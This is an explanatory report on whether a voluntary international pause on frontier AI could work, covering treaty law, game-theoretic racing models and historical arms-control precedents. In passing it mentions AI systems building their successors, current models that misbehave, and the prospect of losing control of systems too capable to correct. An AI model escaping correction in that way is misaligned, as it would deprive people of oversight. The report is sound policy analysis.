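# A voluntary international pause on frontier AI: what it would need and whether it could be run cleanly

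## What is a voluntary pause, and what would make it clean?

A voluntary pause on frontier AI would be an agreement among the companies or countries that build the most capable AI systems to stop making those systems more capable, for a set time or until set conditions are met. Each party would join by choice and keep the right to leave. Nobody has carried one out. Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed various stops and slowdowns, and people who argue about "the pause" often have different proposals in mind.

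### What a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers run an automated process called training, which feeds the network data and adjusts the weights until the output improves. Because engineers do not choose the weights themselves, nobody can set a finished system's goals by hand or be certain how it will act in a new situation, a point Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper includes a full draft treaty and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier development halted.

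Training needs chips, data centres and electricity, together called compute. People usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week. At that rate, sixteen chips would need almost two years for 10^24 FLOP, and 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks for 10^26. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

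Regulators like to measure training compute because the hardware for large training runs is hard to hide and easy to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a possible systemic risk, and that an executive order under President Biden required reporting above 10^26 FLOP.

But compute is only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with roughly a ninth of the compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concludes that even a low ceiling on training compute does not by itself pause AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving. A real pause has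 to cover research as well as large training runs, and research is much harder for an outsider to see.

AI now does a growing share of that research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic wanted laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the process was starting across the industry. His *We Must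 Pace the Frontier* (2026) dates a drastic acceleration to that summer and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) calls full autonomy in this work "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

### Why some people want more time

Most proposals are motivated by worry about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that learning to make AI safe takes time, and that if each generation of systems arrives before anyone has learned to control it, people will eventually lose control of a system too capable to correct. Having AI do the safety research helps a great deal, the paper argues, but the amount of time it has still matters.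 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, concludes that the world should at least be "building the brakes", so that it can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

Carlsmith grants that this argument won't persuade someone who thinks loss of control is fanciful. Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from leading AI conferences, gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. That is a minority, but a startling share for any technology. A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is anywhere near right, people will die during a long pause from diseases that AI could have cured.

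The value of a pause also depends on how people would use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how a dangerous system might behave was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted the option of buying time, and wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

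### Four proposals that share a name

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI work could continue. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but about seven months later Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported that the pause "did not happen".

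**Pacing** means slowing frontier progress without stopping it. Amodei proposes this in his September 2026 essay. He rules out a halt to training and asks for enough time between advances for companies to make each model safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

A **ban until conditions are met** has no end date. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry all signed, and the institute counted more than 134,000 signatures by August 2026. Signatories describe the proposal differently. One, writing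 in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

The Statement prohibits a product that does not exist yet, so on a literal reading a laboratory could keep improving its models until just short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues read it more strictly. They argue that because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the only safe way to honour such a ban is to stop well short of superintelligence, which means pausing frontier work now. The Statement also does not name anyone to decide when the two conditions hold.

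The fourth proposal is a **pause triggered by a failed safety test**. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which government-backed AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold and could halt its development if they found the risk unacceptable. Development continues by default, so this is easier to ask of a government that doubts the danger. But the proposal depends heavily on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's results considerably, and Britain's institute has said that testing cannot certify a system as safe.

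### Who is volunteering

A company can restrain itself even though no law stops it from training the next model, and it can change its mind next quarter. Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company is an example of such restraint. But a leading company acting alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and, as Carlsmith observes, the other companies keep racing when one drops out. Scher and colleagues guess that even if the whole United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

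A state can also volunteer by joining a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34), and it is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter (Article 52). Joining therefore requires consent, but once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith (Article 26), and a party that dislikes the terms has to leave by whatever exit the treaty provides.

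Companies have no such choice once their government has joined. Under Article 27 of the same convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to carry out a treaty, so a government that promises to stop something private firms do has to make them stop. *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, explains that each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, calls these national laws essential because inspections cover private chemical firms as well as government plants. The United States joined voluntarily, but American chemical companies have had to obey the implementing act that Congress passed in 1998. The AI treaty that Scher and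 colleagues drafted has the same structure. Each state promises not to exceed the training limits and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them.

A treaty can therefore be voluntary for states and compulsory for companies. States have no common government, so a treaty binds only those that consent to it. A company is subject to its state's law, though it and its critics can fight a rule in court and, in some countries, through elections. Carlsmith thinks imposing such rules is just what governments are for, since private competitors often cannot coordinate even when all of them would gain by it. The company may still reasonably feel coerced, so calling a pause voluntary is ambiguous unless we specify for whom. The 2023 letter was addressed to laboratories, but it also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

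### Six tests

A pause could be voluntary wherever it needs to be and still go badly. The founders of a well-meant regime might spy on their rivals' industries, or never lift the restrictions. Here, a "clean" pause means one that avoids such outcomes, as judged by six tests. The tests are this report's own way of organising the question and don't come from any treaty or paper.

1. Parties join freely and may leave.
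2. Each party can check the others' compliance without exposing unrelated secrets.
3. Parties answer breaches without armed force.
4. Nobody gains lasting power over others by running the pause.
5. Useful AI and safety research continue.
6. The pause ends by a rule the parties agreed beforehand.

Joining freely requires more than signing a legally valid treaty. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers force but does not mention economic pressure, so a treaty that a state signed to escape sanctions would be valid even though the state had not joined freely. Scher and colleagues are willing to use sanctions on reluctant states. The treaty should also state a right to leave, because under Article 56 states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke suggests that states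 will hesitate to enter an AI agreement they cannot leave, because their view of the risks may change quickly. But an exit clause also worries the states that stay, since a departing state can start training again.

Checking compliance requires access to information that companies keep confidential. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors supervised access to the code and data behind any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and forbids them to take storage devices out of the building. This material can include medical records and trade secrets that are irrelevant to the pause. Carlsmith thinks confidentiality would be harder to protect in any regime that also approves new development, because joint safety evaluations may be difficult to run without sharing the algorithms.

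The test on armed force allows other penalties. Sanctions are coercive, in that they threaten or inflict harm to make a party comply, but a clean pause could still use them against a party that broke its commitments. It could also use Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach. It could not include an attack on a data centre. Scher and colleagues leave that option open, writing that if sanctions fail, states may turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project.

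Whoever decides which training may go ahead during a pause holds a good deal of power over a valuable technology. Concentrated power is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could use their system of chip tracking and researcher monitoring, but argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave perhaps ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, a pause that could be abused in this way would not be clean.

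Most useful AI work seems easy to continue during a pause. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would not have covered most AI work, and the draft treaty has exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Safety research is harder to accommodate, because some of it requires studying capable models, and a method for understanding a model may also help someone build a better one.

Finke reviewed eight past arms-control and environmental regimes and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and dissolving it. Most concentrate on how a dissatisfied member may withdraw. For AI, that gap adds to the fear that a pause everyone expects to be short could become a ban nobody lifts, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes. A fixed end date would address the fear, but developers could spend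 the last months preparing to resume at full speed, and the date might arrive with the safety problem unsolved. An ending that depends on safety avoids this, provided the parties can agree on what counts as safe.

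## Why would a rival slow down by choice?

The usual argument against a pause is that each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. A company or state that races has no competition if its rival pauses, while one that pauses comes second if its rival races. So both race, and both run a risk they could have avoided by agreeing to stop and keeping their word. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of the argument from the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that a one-sided American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

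This argument assumes that the winner benefits from winning. A country that comes first and then loses control of what it has built may end up no better off than the loser. If that is likely enough, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Some AI executives talk as if they were in one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. However, an executive risks nothing by favouring a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

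### A worked example

Some invented numbers show where one game turns into the other. Suppose each side values being the sole winner at 100, a shared outcome at 60, losing at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If a mutual pause still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 95% of 60, or 57, to each side.

If one side breaks the pause while the other keeps it, the cheater wins unless there is a catastrophe. Cheating is therefore worth 100(1 − q), where q is the risk of catastrophe with one racer. This is more than 57 only when q is below 43%. Above that, a side that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to cheat.

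That doesn't get two sides out of a race they are already in. Suppose each side is equally likely to win when both race, so each gets 60 on average if there is no catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe with two racers is r, racing is worth 60(1 − r). A side that pauses while the other races gets the loser's 20 if there is no catastrophe, so pausing alone is worth 20(1 − q). The table shows the value to one side at three illustrative levels of danger.

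| | q = 20%, r = 30% | q = 50%, r = 60% | q = 50%, r = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| It races, rival pauses | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| It pauses, rival races | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Both race | 42 | 24 | 9 |

At the lowest danger this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a side scores higher by racing whether its rival pauses (80 against 57) or races (42 against 16). With q at 50% and r at 60%, it is an assurance game. Each side now does best by pausing if the other pauses, but it still does best by racing if the other races, because stopping alone would lower its score from 24 to 10. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how agreements weaken over time, has the same two outcomes, and mutual racing can persist in it even though restraint benefits both countries.

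Mutual racing is unstable only in the last column, where stopping alone is worth 10 and racing on is worth 9. If one side drops out, the risk of catastrophe falls from 85% to 50%, which is enough to make losing the race the better choice. With these payoffs, stopping alone is better only if the chance of survival with two racers is less than a third of the chance with one. If the second racer adds no danger, mutual racing stays stable at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because a side that stops gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer.

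Roussel and colleagues find a similar gap in a model of two states. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state might still win, and would do so safely. If the states are equally capable and the contest is winner-takes-all, with a small advantage counting for a lot, then by their formulas a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but mutual racing also stays stable until catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. If the technology is more uncertain, so that cutting corners is less sure to win, these thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

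Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the middle column of the table, a side can expect to do better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

### What happens when firms can change speed

In the example, each side chooses once, but AI companies can speed up or slow down whenever they like. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions are ready to handle. It rises at a fixed speed that is slower than racing and that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any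 moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits.

In this model, a firm that paces keeps its capability at the safety threshold as the threshold rises. The incentive to race instead depends on three quantities: the threshold's speed g, the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and the rate β at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability. A racing firm gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, because each firm's extra progress reduces the other's profit. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's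 progress hurts it whether or not it races.

These two amounts are also the cutoffs in the main result. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

- **Low hazard**, below (1 − g)(α − β): racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing together.
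- **Intermediate hazard**, between the cutoffs: racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing pays both firms more, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **High hazard**, above (1 − g)α: pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. A leading firm gains by keeping to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows, because the leader's capability sets the level of danger.

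At intermediate hazard, the loss from slowing down can be tiny and still keep firms racing. In one illustration, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. This loss of about 1.5% is enough to rule out the slowdown.

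Faster safety research helps but may not remove the problem. If the threshold moves at 90% of racing speed instead of 50%, a racer gains only a fifth as much extra capability, and both cutoffs fall by the same proportion. But the firms also move past the threshold only a fifth as fast, so racing becomes less dangerous as well as less rewarding. When danger rises in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, these two effects nearly cancel as safety research approaches racing speed. If danger rises slowly enough with distance, racing therefore remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to keeping up.

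Firms can also sustain pacing with a threat that if either one departs from the threshold, both will race from then on. This works only if they notice a breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it, during which a cheater builds a lead that it keeps. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. That is a reason to want outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei has proposed.

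The model probably makes restraint look easier than it is by assuming that both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is and where the safety threshold lies. Nobody knows either of those things about frontier AI. But the firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, which probably makes restraint look harder than it is. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the outcome depends heavily on where the firms start. If capability is already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to disaster.

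### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model, which suggests that looking too closely at a rival can be dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The lower the winner's safety level, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The teams' enmity ranges from indifference about who wins to considering a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

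Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and capability varies over twice the range of safety. By the paper's formulas, if no team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, and if everyone knows everything, it is 42%. Cutting corners makes disaster more likely, and a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether doing so would win the race, whereas a team that sees a rival just behind it can. Starting from the 42% case, halving the enmity lowers the risk to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%.

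This would be a problem for a pause, because inspections are likely to show rivals how capable each other's systems are. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state that is behind sometimes wins. In this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. Making capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

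Their historical cases suggest that a country may speed up either because it overestimates a rival or because it learns how far the rival has got. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. After Sputnik, however, Washington sped up because it had learned how far the Soviets had got. A few cases picked to illustrate a model can't test it, but these make it hard to believe that secrecy is always safer. For frontier AI, whether secrecy is safer depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, which is among the things people disagree about most.

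Knowing whether a rival has stopped is also different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies how the speed of detecting a stop affects a race between two firms, in a model where stopping is permanent. If each firm learns of the other's stop too slowly, both may race forever. The model then adds each firm's suspicion that its rival is a fanatic that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and faster monitoring can at first do harm, because quick detection tempts each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Going first becomes safe enough only when detection is faster still. One way round this would be for both to stop on an agreed date under checks already running, though a firm that distrusts its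 rival enough would still refuse.

### When the argument for pausing fails

Suppose now that the two sides disagree about the danger, so that one believes the middle column of the table and the other believes the first. The side that believes the first column races whatever its rival does. The more worried side expects this and gets 10 by pausing and 24 by racing, so it races too. It would do the same if it only strongly suspected that its rival doubted the danger. Roussel and colleagues, who treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact that both states share, argue that governments are coming to take it more seriously. Their evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government AI safety institutes that followed. But founding an institute is a much smaller step than halting an industry, so this is weak evidence that any government would now rather pause.

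The people deciding may also not bear the losses. A president who would be voted out for falling behind might see losing the race as no better than catastrophe. If the loser's payoff in the middle column is set to 0, the confidence this leader needs before pausing rises from 67% to 74%. Leaders who think mainly about the next few years will discount a disaster that might come later, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* less patience shrinks the range in which pacing is an equilibrium. Some leaders also have a lot to gain personally. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether someone now in power dies of old age.

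More players usually make matters worse. If each of ten rivals is independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that they all do is only about 60%, below the two-thirds that the example requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, in 37 countries in 2020. With that many developers, the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone. Few of those programmes could have built a frontier model, though, and Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. The number of companies matters even within one country. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though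 reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some models, however, a pause can still work with many firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that their result for two firms extends to any number if everyone can immediately see who has stopped.

Finally, some people think that winning is worth the risk. The LessWrong post calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be before cheating on a pause stops being worthwhile. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. People who regard extinction as incomparably worse than losing a race will therefore want a pause even when the risk is quite small. But anyone who expects AI to end most disease may think a pause is itself a disaster. If delay cut the value of the shared outcome in the worked example from 60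 to 30, a mutual pause would be worth only 28.5, and both sides would rather race than pause unless the risk with two racers exceeded 52.5%. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Trust and inspection would not get two such rivals to stop, because both prefer racing to a mutual pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would get and overlook that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The second point seems right to the extent that rivals watch each other, but it won't persuade someone who is sure the rival will race anyway.

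### What would bring both sides in

A voluntary pause between companies or states therefore requires both sides to believe in the danger, though they need not agree on how likely it is. In the example, if one side put the risk of catastrophe when only one party races at 45% and the other put it at 90%, neither would want to cheat on a pause that the other kept. A party that doubts the danger might still agree in advance to pause if a safety test fails, since it would expect the test to go well.

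Each party also has to gain, and a pause that preserves the current ranking may offer little to whoever is behind. Suppose the shared outcome is worth 80 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, instead of 60 to each. After the 5% risk, a pause is worth 38 to the laggard, so it would cheat at any risk below 62%, whereas the leader would cheat only below 24%. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. One remedy is for the leader to compensate the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader in the example transferred 15 points of benefit, a pause would be worth about 52 to the laggard and about 62 to the leader. At a 50% risk, neither would then gain by cheating, whereas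 the laggard would gain without the transfer.

The remaining condition is confidence that the other side will comply, and how much a party needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose that in the middle column of the table, a side that paused while its rival raced could discover this early and resume, ending up with 20 instead of 10. Pausing would then make sense if it thought its rival at least 36% likely to comply, instead of 67%. A government or company that can catch cheating quickly can therefore join a pause with a rival it doesn't much trust.

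## Have rivals ever stopped a technology by agreement?

Rivals have agreed several times to stop developing or using a technology, and some of those agreements held. Five are similar enough to a voluntary pause on frontier AI to be worth comparing. All the parties joined by choice, although the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put trade pressure on countries that stayed out.

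| | Who joined | How others could check | What continued | How it ended | Did anyone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Detection from abroad, no inspectors | Weapons design and production | Soviet Union resumed testing | Openly abandoned |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide | Published work, no inspectors | Most genetics research | Safety rules replaced it | No known breach |
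| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | 189 states by 2026 | No inspections | Peaceful and defensive research | Still in force | Soviet Union, secretly |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987–2019 | United States, Soviet Union | On-site inspections, satellites | Other missiles | United States withdrew | Russia, according to Washington |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | 24 countries at first, now nearly all | National reports, air measurements | Substitute chemicals | Still in force | Some illegal production |

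### Promises without inspectors

The nearest thing to a pause that researchers imposed on themselves is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put virus DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells. A colleague objected, and Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974, with the technique spreading, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*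 records that everyone complied.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Some work required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. No law backed the guidelines, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that the dangers were small.

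The pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended better than any other precedent, partly because the scientists had planned from the start for a conference to decide how to resume. But the pause delayed only a few experiments by a few months, and no large industry depended on the results. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the model would work on newer controversies, which often involve economic self-interest and irreconcilable moral views. He also thought it mattered that the scientists settled the issue before an entrenched opposition formed. Frontier AI already involves economic self-interest and entrenched opposition.

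The claim that everyone complied also covers only scientists who worked in the open. By the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union had secretly begun a programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The organisers could not have found out whether its scientists ran any of the deferred experiments. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks he would have helped the participants understand that threat.

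A later attempt at scientific self-restraint failed. Several veterans of the 1970s debate joined calls for a voluntary ban on heritable changes to human DNA and, according to *Trust in Science*, presented Asilomar as a precedent. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. One scientist with fairly ordinary equipment had broken the norm. A lone defector is less of a worry for frontier AI because it takes a great deal of compute.

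Governments have done worse when they relied on promises. In 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no treaty in force and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume, but would give notice first. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb within two days. By the end of October it had tested the largest bomb in history. A test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it still observed the moratorium. An AI pause that covered only large training runs would likewise let participants prepare for the next run while complying.

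The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no verification provisions, partly because a weapons programme is hard to tell from legitimate biology. The Soviet Union joined and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Imperiale and Casadevall still count the convention a success, because in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. That is weak evidence for the treaty, since states may have held back because germs are unpredictable weapons and a victim might retaliate with nuclear ones. It is also little comfort for AI, because a pause is meant to prevent development, which this treaty failed to do.

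### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors are the obvious way to check that states are complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse them because inspection thorough enough to show compliance may also show a rival how to attack the inspected state.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ the chance that the watcher catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement is worth to the cheater at most, k is the cost of arming, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The cheater loses S whether it is caught or succeeds, because a success soon becomes obvious. Ignoring a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

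[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S + k ≥ λG.

Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and G is 30. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher needs at least a 38% chance of catching it. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the watcher needs at least 71%. The faster a cheater can succeed, the more closely the watcher has to watch, which is a bad sign for an AI pause if systems begin to improve themselves.

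Speed alone does not rule out a deal, though. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, enough inspection would always make an agreement possible, however quickly a cheater could arm. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than without the agreement. But inspectors also learn other things, and past some level of openness, the watcher would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement. If that level is lower than the level needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

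Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

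Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval limits restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, until Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972, once they could count missile silos with spy satellites.

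The INF Treaty, which eliminated all land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. The final terms gave inspectors continuous access to only one production plant. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and five years later it withdrew from the treaty.

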